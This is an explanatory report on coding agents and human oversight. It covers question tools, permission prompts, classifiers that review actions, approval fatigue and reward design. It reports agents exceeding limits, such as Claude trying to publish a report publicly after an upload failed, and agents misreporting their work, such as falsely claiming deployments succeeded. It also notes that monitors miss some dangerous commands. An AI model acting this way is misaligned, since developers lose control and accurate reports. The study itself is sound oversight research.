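A plan can also show the developer a gap that the agent missed. If the agent in the online shop plans to "charge £4.95 on every order when the delivery service is down", the developer can see that the plan doesn't account for overseas parcels. The developer couldn't see this mistake in a plan that only mentioned "a fallback rate".

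### Getting agents to use the tools

In HiL-Dynamics, published in May 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested whether agents use their question tools. They ran HiL-Bench tasks in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM-5.1. OpenCode had no question tool, so they gave it one like HiL-Bench's.

With the default settings, all the agents rarely asked the developer questions. Some harnesses strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started writing code. Codex, for example, had restricted its question tool to Plan mode in February.

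The researchers then added a detailed file of advice on when and how to ask, repeated it in the main instructions, and gave every agent the custom question tool. Agents used the custom tool much more effectively than the ones built into their harnesses. The table shows the models' pass@3 scores before and after these changes, alongside their scores in SWE-agent that spring.

| Model | Product harness, default | Product harness, customised | SWE-agent |
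|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 7% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 3% | 15% | 27% |

The comparison with SWE-agent is rough because the HiL-Dynamics runs may not have covered all 300 tasks. But it suggests that the default settings suppressed questions the models could ask when their instructions encouraged it.

Different wording worked for different agents. The original advice told agents to ask if they "cannot resolve it from the codebase". Claude Code often treated something in the code as a good enough answer, so it didn't ask. When the researchers reworded the advice to rule out even implicit answers from the code, Claude Code's success rate rose by 22% in relative terms, or at most about three percentage points, since its best score was 15%. The same change had no effect on Codex.

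When the researchers combined the stricter rule with phrases such as "MUST ask" and a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't, Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, and solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so an agent that asks 0.5 questions per attempt can rarely resolve them all. Given the same instructions, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and solved 12% of tasks.

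Trinh and colleagues say the stricter rule had no effect on Codex because Codex already asked about as much as it could. That can't be true of the default version, which asked one question every two attempts, so they presumably tested the rule on a version they had already customised. Their broader explanation is that Claude Code tends to rely on its own inferences from the code even when given strong instructions, while Codex mostly does as it is told. An instruction that helps one agent can make another worse.

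The harness also changed how the same model worked. GPT-5.5 asked questions early in SWE-agent but explored the code first in Codex. In its failed runs, it did little checking in SWE-agent, while in Codex it often submitted work despite visible errors.

Developers shouldn't simply copy the wording that scored best. A rule against inferring anything from the code helps on HiL-Bench because the code never contains the answers. In an ordinary project, it would make the agent ask about facts it could have looked up. Asking more questions also carries a security risk, since *ASPI* (2026) found that asking for clarification can make agents more vulnerable to malicious instructions in the material they receive.

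There appears to be no later run of HiL-Dynamics with newer models. The much higher HiL-Bench scores from December don't measure how often the newer models ask under a product's default settings.

### When nobody answers

*Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) reports that three times in July 2026, Claude Code asked a developer a question, then picked an answer itself and started work while the developer was still thinking. Claude Code had a 60-second limit, after which it continued without an answer from the developer. Anthropic turned the limit off by default in a release the same month.

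Questions in Claude Code now stay open until the developer answers. Anthropic still offers an optional time limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. If the limit expires, Claude Code submits any options the developer had already selected and tells Claude that the developer may be away. Claude then uses its own judgement and can ask again later. The timer doesn't run while the terminal reports that its window is in focus, which should keep the limit from expiring while the developer is still thinking.

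Some developers want an agent to carry on without an answer. In a post for Trilogy AI, Stephen J. Barr describes running more than 40 agent sessions at once across five or six projects. He wants an agent to ask, then use its best judgement if he doesn't reply. Someone with a single agent loses little by making it wait, but Barr could leave dozens idle. A guess made after an unanswered question is also easier to find than a silent one, because the question remains in the record.

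A September 2026 test version of Codex let the agent keep working while its questions waited in a queue, according to *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026). The developer saw a count of waiting questions and could answer or skip each one.

The table shows what happens to a question in different circumstances.

| Circumstances | What happens to the question |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary session | It waits, unless the developer has set a limit |
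| Claude Code, background session | It waits, even if the developer has set a limit |
| Claude Code, subagent | The subagent has no question tool |
| Claude Code, unattended run with prompts switched off | The harness removes the question tool |
| Codex, spring 2026 | It waits, but disappears if the agent's turn ends first |
| Codex, September 2026 test version | It waits in a queue while the agent works |

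A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts to handle part of a job. In Claude Code, a subagent can ask the developer for permission to run a command but cannot ask what the developer wants. The main agent sees only the subagent's final result, so a subagent that finds the overseas rate is missing has to say so there, and the main agent then has to pass the question on to the developer. Hidden subagents in OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through chat apps, also cannot use its question tool.

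When Claude Code runs from a script, there may be no one to approve its actions, so it refuses any that need approval. According to Anthropic, if the developer has switched prompts off, it also sends Claude a message that nobody can approve the action and not to retry it, and the run continues. The final record can list the refusals, but somebody has to read it. An unattended agent that needs a missing fact can only guess or report the gap at the end.

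For such runs, *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* suggests telling the agent to choose the most conservative interpretation and mark the decision with a code comment, which at least discloses the guess.

### Exceptions that do not depend on the agent

Rules can trigger an exception even if the agent has not detected a problem. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox that typically limits it to the current project and blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Its approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. In Claude Code, developers can list commands that always need approval. They can also cap the number of turns or the spending of a scripted run, according to OCDevel's notes on the tool.

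Each trigger catches only certain problems:

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A listed command | That command as written | The same action in another form |
| The edge of the sandbox | Attempts to reach files or networks outside it | A wrong change inside the project |
| A step or spending limit | An agent that keeps working without finishing | A wrong result that took few steps |
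| A failing test | Behaviour that breaks the test | Anything the tests don't cover |
| A classifier that reviews actions | Actions that look dangerous or exceed the request | Ordinary-looking actions based on a misunderstanding |

The classifier is also a model and uses judgement, but the harness controls when it runs, so the working agent doesn't have to recognise a problem first.

None of these triggers can reliably detect a misread intention. Suppose the agent in the shop mistakes the rate for returned parcels for the missing delivery rate. It edits one file inside the project, uses no listed command, finishes quickly and passes the tests. Claude Code doesn't send such an edit to its classifier. Even if it did, the classifier normally wouldn't receive the contents of the settings file, because Claude Code's requests to it leave out the contents of files the agent has read. This protects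 the classifier from malicious text in those files, but also means it can't check whether the agent understood them.

A step limit also doesn't show why an agent has taken so long. It stops an agent that is near the end of a long, useful job as well as one that is stuck at a locked folder. ImpasseBench's monitor, by contrast, could report to the agent which obstacle it had met.

Claude Code's classifier can enforce a restriction the developer has stated. If the developer writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until the developer lifts the restriction, even if Claude thinks the condition has been met. This protection can disappear in a long session if the harness shortens the conversation and drops that message. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

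### A second model in place of the developer

Permission prompts are meant to let developers catch bad actions. In Claude Code, developers approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 97% doesn't prove that developers are careless, because most commands are probably safe. A plan also gives them more to disagree with, since it shows what the agent thinks they want.

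Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Over a session, testers came to resemble Taylor's manager, who initialled every report on his desk. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

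The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also evaluating a feature it wanted people to adopt. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline during a session suggests that each prompt becomes less useful when prompts are frequent.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier instead of routine permission prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026 and later extended it to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The classifier blocks actions such as deploying to production, changing shared systems and deleting files that existed before the session. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user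 for a decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. In an unattended run, Claude Code refuses the action and Claude keeps working.

OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

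In a synthetic test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. But using a wrong delivery rate would normally be among the 9,280 actions it never reviewed. OpenAI's *Auto-review* also notes that the reviewer reviews nothing if the developer has set approvals to "never".

Fewer permission prompts should leave developers with more attention for real questions. However, Claude Code's auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so it discourages some necessary questions as well as unnecessary ones. According to Anthropic, Claude still asks when the prompt or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) explicitly relies on questions. A developer who wants to hear about missing requirements should say so in the request.

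### What a usable question contains

A coding agent should ask only about things that the developer alone can decide. OpenClaw reserves its question tool for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user", and excludes routine confirmations and anything the agent can settle from the request, the code or a sensible default.

The developer may have been doing something else for an hour, so the question also has to make sense without the rest of the run. "How should I handle overseas orders?" would send them back to the code. A more useful version has four parts:

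| Part | Example from the online shop |
|---|---|
| The gap | The project has a £4.95 fallback rate for UK parcels but none for overseas parcels |
| The options | Charge overseas customers £15, or hold their orders until the delivery service recovers |
| The recommended default | Hold the orders, because overseas delivery often costs more than £15 |
| What happens without an answer | The agent adds the UK rate and leaves overseas checkout unchanged |

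This is close to a project manager's exception report. If the agent states what it found, the developer can correct a misunderstanding as well as answer the question. They might know, for example, that another team keeps overseas rates in a separate system.

Developers can reply faster when a question comes with a list of answers, but the right answer may not be on the list. Claude Code and Codex therefore let the developer type a different one. A similar LangChain tool does the same for multiple-choice questions, according to *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, the text that explains the tool to a model. Recommending a default answer saves more time, but a developer who approves almost every permission prompt may accept recommendations just as automatically. Including the reason for the recommendation gives the developer something to check.

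If the developer doesn't answer, the agent should do something that is easy to reverse. It could leave overseas checkout unchanged, since those orders already fail when the delivery service is down, but it shouldn't charge £15, because the shop may have to cover the difference on every parcel it sends. Claude Code's tool has fields for the question and the options, but the agent has to explain in the text what it will do without an answer.

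### One interruption or several

Much of the time a developer spends on a question goes to switching attention. Suppose a developer needs four minutes to catch up on an agent's work and one minute to answer each question. Two separate questions take ten minutes, while two questions together take six. If every agent asks two questions an hour, asking them together raises the number of agents one developer can answer from six to ten.

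Permission requests are easier to combine because they are often nearly identical. When several actions in OpenAI's Codex need access to the same network destination at once, the tool can group them into one prompt, and a single approval allows them all.

Questions about requirements are harder to combine because the agent finds the gaps at different times. If it holds the first question until it has three more, it must either wait or build on a guess. An agent should ask about the goal immediately, because those answers become less useful soonest, but it can often save questions about individual values for a natural break.

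Some questions also depend on earlier answers. If the developer decides to hold overseas orders, the agent no longer needs to know what to charge for them. Asking both questions at once would waste the developer's time, so CONTRA asks its questions one at a time.

A queue like the one in Codex's test version lets the agent ask as soon as it finds a gap and lets the developer answer several questions at once. This works well if the agent has other work that doesn't depend on the answers. If it continues with the part it asked about, it has to guess, and it may have to rewrite that part when the answer arrives.

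## Whether the agent or the developer catches problems in everyday use

In a benchmark, researchers know which questions an agent should ask because they created the gaps. Nobody knows this for everyday work, so studies of real sessions count how often the agent or the developer steps in. The agent can stop to ask a question, or the developer can interrupt it or object after it finishes. The counts differ a lot between studies, and all of them leave out problems that neither side noticed.

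### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude's questions with developers' interruptions in 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Developers also interrupted more on complex tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

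The blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude stops to ask twice as often as people interrupt it. This compares Claude with people rather than hard tasks with easy ones. An agent could double its questions on hard tasks and still ask less often than developers interrupt it.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why developers interrupted | Share |
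|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
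| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Vague requests and missing access are clearly blockers, and together they account for 25% of Claude's stops. The choices between approaches probably include some that only the developer could make and others that Claude could have settled alone. Developers most often interrupted to supply context or corrections, some of which Claude may have needed but hadn't asked for.

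Anthropic takes the extra questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the results. The counts don't show whether Claude asks when it should (recall) or only when it should (precision). Claude also did the classifying, and the researchers couldn't check the conversations by hand because of privacy rules.

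Developers with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a prompt and stopping.) Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

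That would make experienced users active managers by exception in Bass's sense. But they may also have given Claude harder tasks, which would need more corrections under any style of supervision. Interruptions in 9% of turns also don't show that users were watching during the rest.

Anthropic also examined agents that its customers build themselves. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

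### Fewer questions in public projects

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a different balance in public projects. By September 2026 their collection had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Developers interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They pushed back after about 46% of turns, roughly 15 times as often as Claude asked for clarification.

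Baumann and colleagues were surprised that Claude asked so much less often than in Anthropic's study, and don't explain why. They may have counted only uses of Claude Code's question tool, whereas Anthropic's classifier could also have recognised questions in ordinary text. The developers also differ, since those in SWE-chat are early adopters of a logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from that tool's own code project. Changes to Claude Code are a less likely explanation, because the rates in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September.

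The 46% includes developers who changed their minds, for example by writing "actually, let's do X instead" after the agent had done what they first asked, so it is not a failure rate. The small language model that labelled the messages agreed with human annotators on whether a message was pushback in only 79% of test cases. The collection also misses some complete failures, because a developer who throws away all of an agent's work never saves the session log.

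Developers often interrupted Claude just as it finished a plan. The command that ends plan mode made up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Claude Code users also reject 39% of plans. Together, these figures suggest that developers catch more problems when they can read what the agent intends to do.

### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what the objections were about. The researchers collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including some from an early version of SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 picked out episodes in which a developer corrected or resisted the agent. A second pass discarded nearly half of them because the conversation didn't support that description, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

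Some episodes involved more than one kind of problem, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Problem | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Reported its work inaccurately | 22.58% | Claimed that a deployment had succeeded |
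| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Broke a feature that had worked before |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% | Blamed stored temporary files for an error in one source file |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed the code when asked only to explain it |
| Ran a command wrongly | 2.87% | Used an incorrect file path |

Underspecified requests caused 44.10% of the misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes. The agent might have prevented those by asking a good question, but asking would not have helped when it broke a clear instruction. The 22.58% for inaccurate reports is a share of complaints, so it isn't comparable with the finding that 37% of sampled reports contained an unfaithful claim.

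Some developers told the agent not to ask for confirmation and complained that it kept asking even after they objected. Other agents marked tasks as done without the approval that the developer had required. Tang and colleagues group both complaints under broken instructions and don't count them separately, so we can't tell from their data which is more common. Changing only how often an agent asks would fix one complaint and worsen the other.

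In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Damage reached outside systems more often in command-line sessions (7.82% of damaging episodes) than in code editors (1.60%). Tang and colleagues suggest this is because command-line agents have a broader scope, which includes deploying software and calling outside services.

Only 9.33% of episodes were visibly resolved in the conversation. Of these, 91.49% needed explicit correction from the developer, 5.52% ended with the developer taking over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. The data include an episode only if the developer objects, so they normally leave out mistakes that the agent fixes before anyone complains. The low self-correction figure therefore doesn't show that agents rarely fix their own mistakes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, agents recovered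 from at least one error in 71% of successful runs.

Complaints became less frequent relative to the number of developer messages between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the decline may come from a move to command-line tools, where Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13 in code editors. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work made up a smaller share of complaints over the period, while violated instructions and inaccurate reports made up a larger share. Complaints about inaccurate reports could still have become less frequent. If total complaints fell from 100 to 60 and those about inaccurate reports from 20 to 15, their share would rise from 20% to 25%.

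### Problems that nobody reports

Complaints can fall because agents make fewer mistakes or because developers notice fewer of them. If m is the share of turns with a mistake, n the chance that the developer notices it, and w the chance that they then write to the agent about it, mistakes lead to complaints in a share of turns equal to

m × n × w.

Suppose that 20% of turns contain a mistake, and that developers notice half of these and complain about every one they notice. Complaints will appear in the logs for 10% of turns. If mistakes then fall to 15% of turns but busier developers notice only a third of them, complaints will fall by half, to 5%. Mistakes will have fallen by only a quarter, and 10% of turns will still contain an unnoticed mistake.

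If the agent guessed the shop's delivery rate wrong without saying it had guessed, that would be one of those unnoticed mistakes, and the log would look the same as if the rate were right. Developers also fix small coding errors themselves without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably covers broken instructions more fully than minor faults in the code.

A check that doesn't rely on the developer can reveal some of the problems developers miss. Baumann and colleagues used Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, to compare projects before and after each saved change. Changes introduced 0.47 possible weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents wrote virtually all the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. A third of the findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside build scripts, and many may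 be harmless. Still, developers pushed back about as often in sessions where agents wrote the code as in sessions where people did, even though the agents' code had more of these possible weaknesses.

### Watching a system that usually works

Even a developer who means to check everything may not manage it. Drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that automation can leave people with the hardest part of the job, which is monitoring a system they no longer operate. They add that the less often the system fails, the less practice people get at catching the remaining failures. A developer whose agent gets one task in a hundred wrong, rather than one in five, may go weeks without seeing a mistake and so has less chance to learn what its mistakes look like.

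Aviation researchers distinguish management by consent, in which an automated system acts only after the pilot agrees, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot objects. Olson and Sarter found in 2000 that airline pilots generally preferred management by consent, but less so when they were busy or short of time. Coding tools offer both, through permission prompts that require the developer's consent and automatic approval that lets the agent continue unless the developer interrupts. Busy developers have the same reason as busy pilots to choose automatic approval, but they also have less attention to spare for noticing when to object.

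Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command.

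Many respondents wanted the agent to raise these problems itself. 57% said agents should pause when instructions are ambiguous, and 65% said they should pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task were more likely than others to want a pause for ambiguous instructions (66% versus 40%).

Most respondents (83%) said agents reduced their workload. But 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, especially understanding code they had not written and keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was slightly more common among those who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, but the survey can't show which came first.

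The kind of work had little effect on how closely developers supervised it. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while the type of activity, such as documentation or security work, explained only 2.1%. Under the p × L > c rule, supervision should become much closer as the possible loss grows. The result suggests that many developers supervise by habit, although average ratings for broad activities could hide some developers who are careful with particular tasks.

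Knowledge of the subject probably helps developers catch problems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Claude rated each person's expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so the study's measure of expertise isn't cleanly separate from success at correcting the agent.

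Experts also had more to supervise, because each of their prompts led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for novices. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Using £5.00 for a missing delivery rate can look like a small decision about how to write the code, but it sets a price that the shop's owner would want to choose.

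### Approving out of habit

When an agent asks for approval often, developers gradually stop looking closely at what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The company's paid testers, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

Approval fatigue makes needless questions more harmful than the earlier calculations assumed, because those counted only the minutes a developer spends on each answer. A developer who has clicked "yes" on forty harmless requests may click it out of habit on the forty-first, even if that one matters. An agent with low precision can therefore make its good questions less useful as well as waste time on bad ones.

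For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One practitioner explained that reading every request would defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

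They still did some supervising. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents mid-task. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports, which probably make people look more careful than they are.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not much more careful with permission requests. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, and chance could explain the difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). This may be because heavy users hear about more problems and see more prompts, but the difference remained after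 Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be sensible, but developers can't always tell which commands are harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine even though the script can contain any commands. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear.

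According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either switched to a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in which a classifier reviewed the actions. The sessions weren't a random sample, and developers may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the comparison doesn't prove that the classifier prevented harm.

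The programmer Simon Willison agrees that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that Anthropic's classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in its test. A developer who relies on it completely has nothing else to stop the commands it misses.

### Rules set in advance

A supervisor can decide beforehand which requests to see, as a project board does when it sets tolerances. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually, a second had a model review them, and a third wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. Each rule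 could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18. But the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval and 14 points lower than with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

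Individual approval worked best here, although it produced the most prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, whereas Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more. The participants may also have approved some actions because they liked the result, even though they hadn't asked for it. Developers might choose differently, but they face the same difficulty if they set most rules to "ask".

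### Reviewing the finished code

If nobody catches a problem while the agent works, a reviewer may find it in the finished change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes to public projects during 2025. They sorted 11,429 reviews by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' work at the time. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

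Yu and colleagues think reviewers became less careful. The changes stayed about the same size, so smaller changes don't explain the rise in approvals. Approval of people's changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time on each change.

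But the agents improved during 2025, and better code should get more approvals and fewer comments even from a reviewer who reads every line. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation. A team could check by adding known faults to a few changes before review and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

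## Training agents to ask and to admit failure

Tired reviewers miss problems, so it would help if agents reported more of them unprompted. AI companies can encourage this with reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whether an agent learns to ask questions and admit failure depends on how its attempts are scored.

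### Why guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so a model can expect a higher score from guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames this scoring for much of the confident guessing that survives training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

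SWE-bench was one of the nine. On a benchmark that scores only passing tests, an agent that reports a missing delivery rate gets zero. An agent that makes up a rate also gets zero if the rate is wrong, but it might guess correctly and pass.

Test scores can shape a model even if nobody trains it on the test, because companies use them to choose data, training methods and model versions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

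The paper also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced the number of right answers, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject it.

### A penalty for wrong answers

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing earns an average of

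p − (1 − p) × k.

"I don't know" still earns 0, so guessing pays only when p / (1 − p) is greater than k. To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test should set

k = t / (1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. One that is 70% sure should decline, because answering would lose it 0.2 points on average. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%. In the earlier example, where an agent should ask unless it is about 96% sure, the matching penalty is 23 points.

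The table applies the 3-point penalty to two made-up agents, each with 100 coding tasks.

| | Always submits a solution | Admits when it is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 60 | 58 |
| Wrong solutions | 40 | 7 |
| Tasks reported as unfinished | 0 | 35 |
| Score without a penalty | 60 | 58 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −60 | 37 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the first agent higher, although a developer using that agent would have to find 40 faulty solutions among 100 that all look finished. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to use such penalties and state them in the instructions, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise hold back.

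A penalty works only if the model can tell its good guesses from its bad ones, which the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment could barely do. An agent that is always 90% confident would keep guessing under a 3-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues also leave out errors caused by context the model doesn't have, such as misreading a question about phones from someone who meant landlines. The shop's missing delivery rate is the same kind of gap. A penalty discourages an agent from inventing the rate but doesn't teach it to notice that the rate is missing.

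A model that answers "I don't know" on a test is finished with that question, but a coding agent that asks for help can get an answer and finish the job. Training an agent to ask therefore requires someone or something to answer its questions.

### Rewarding questions that find a blocker

HiL-Bench already had a simulated person who could reply, so Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues used it for training as well as testing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026) describes how they trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model. The model got 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker, and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant question or repeat of one it had already resolved. At the end of the task, it also got points equal to the share of blockers it had found. Finding three of four blockers and asking two irrelevant questions would give it 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75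 = 1.45 points.

Elfeki and colleagues trained the model separately on software and database tasks, with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each case. Ask-F1, the benchmark's combined measure of recall and precision, rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more tasks, although the reward did not depend on solving them. Training on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks and vice versa, by smaller amounts.

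Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, and not just rules for one kind of task. The carry-over from one task set to the other supports this, but it may have a simpler explanation. Every task in both sets had at least three blockers, and the same judge model decided which questions to answer, so the model could have improved on both sets just by learning to expect several gaps and to phrase its questions narrowly enough for the judge. Testing the trained model on tasks with no missing information would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that had learned only to expect gaps would still ask questions.

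The reward also has a fairly small penalty for questions that miss. On a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a miss loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%, even if five in six such questions are needless. A developer with one agent might accept that many needless questions, given the 4% threshold in the earlier example, but a developer with ten agents probably wouldn't.

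### Which missing information matters

HiL-Bench's reward gives all blockers equal weight. In *Asking What Matters* (April 2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig tried to find out which missing details do the most damage. They read expert notes on 112 vague reports from SWE-bench and sorted the gaps into six kinds. They then had GPT-5 rewrite each of the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified three times, leaving out different kinds of information. An agent that asked no questions solved 23.7% of 700 rewritten tasks, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

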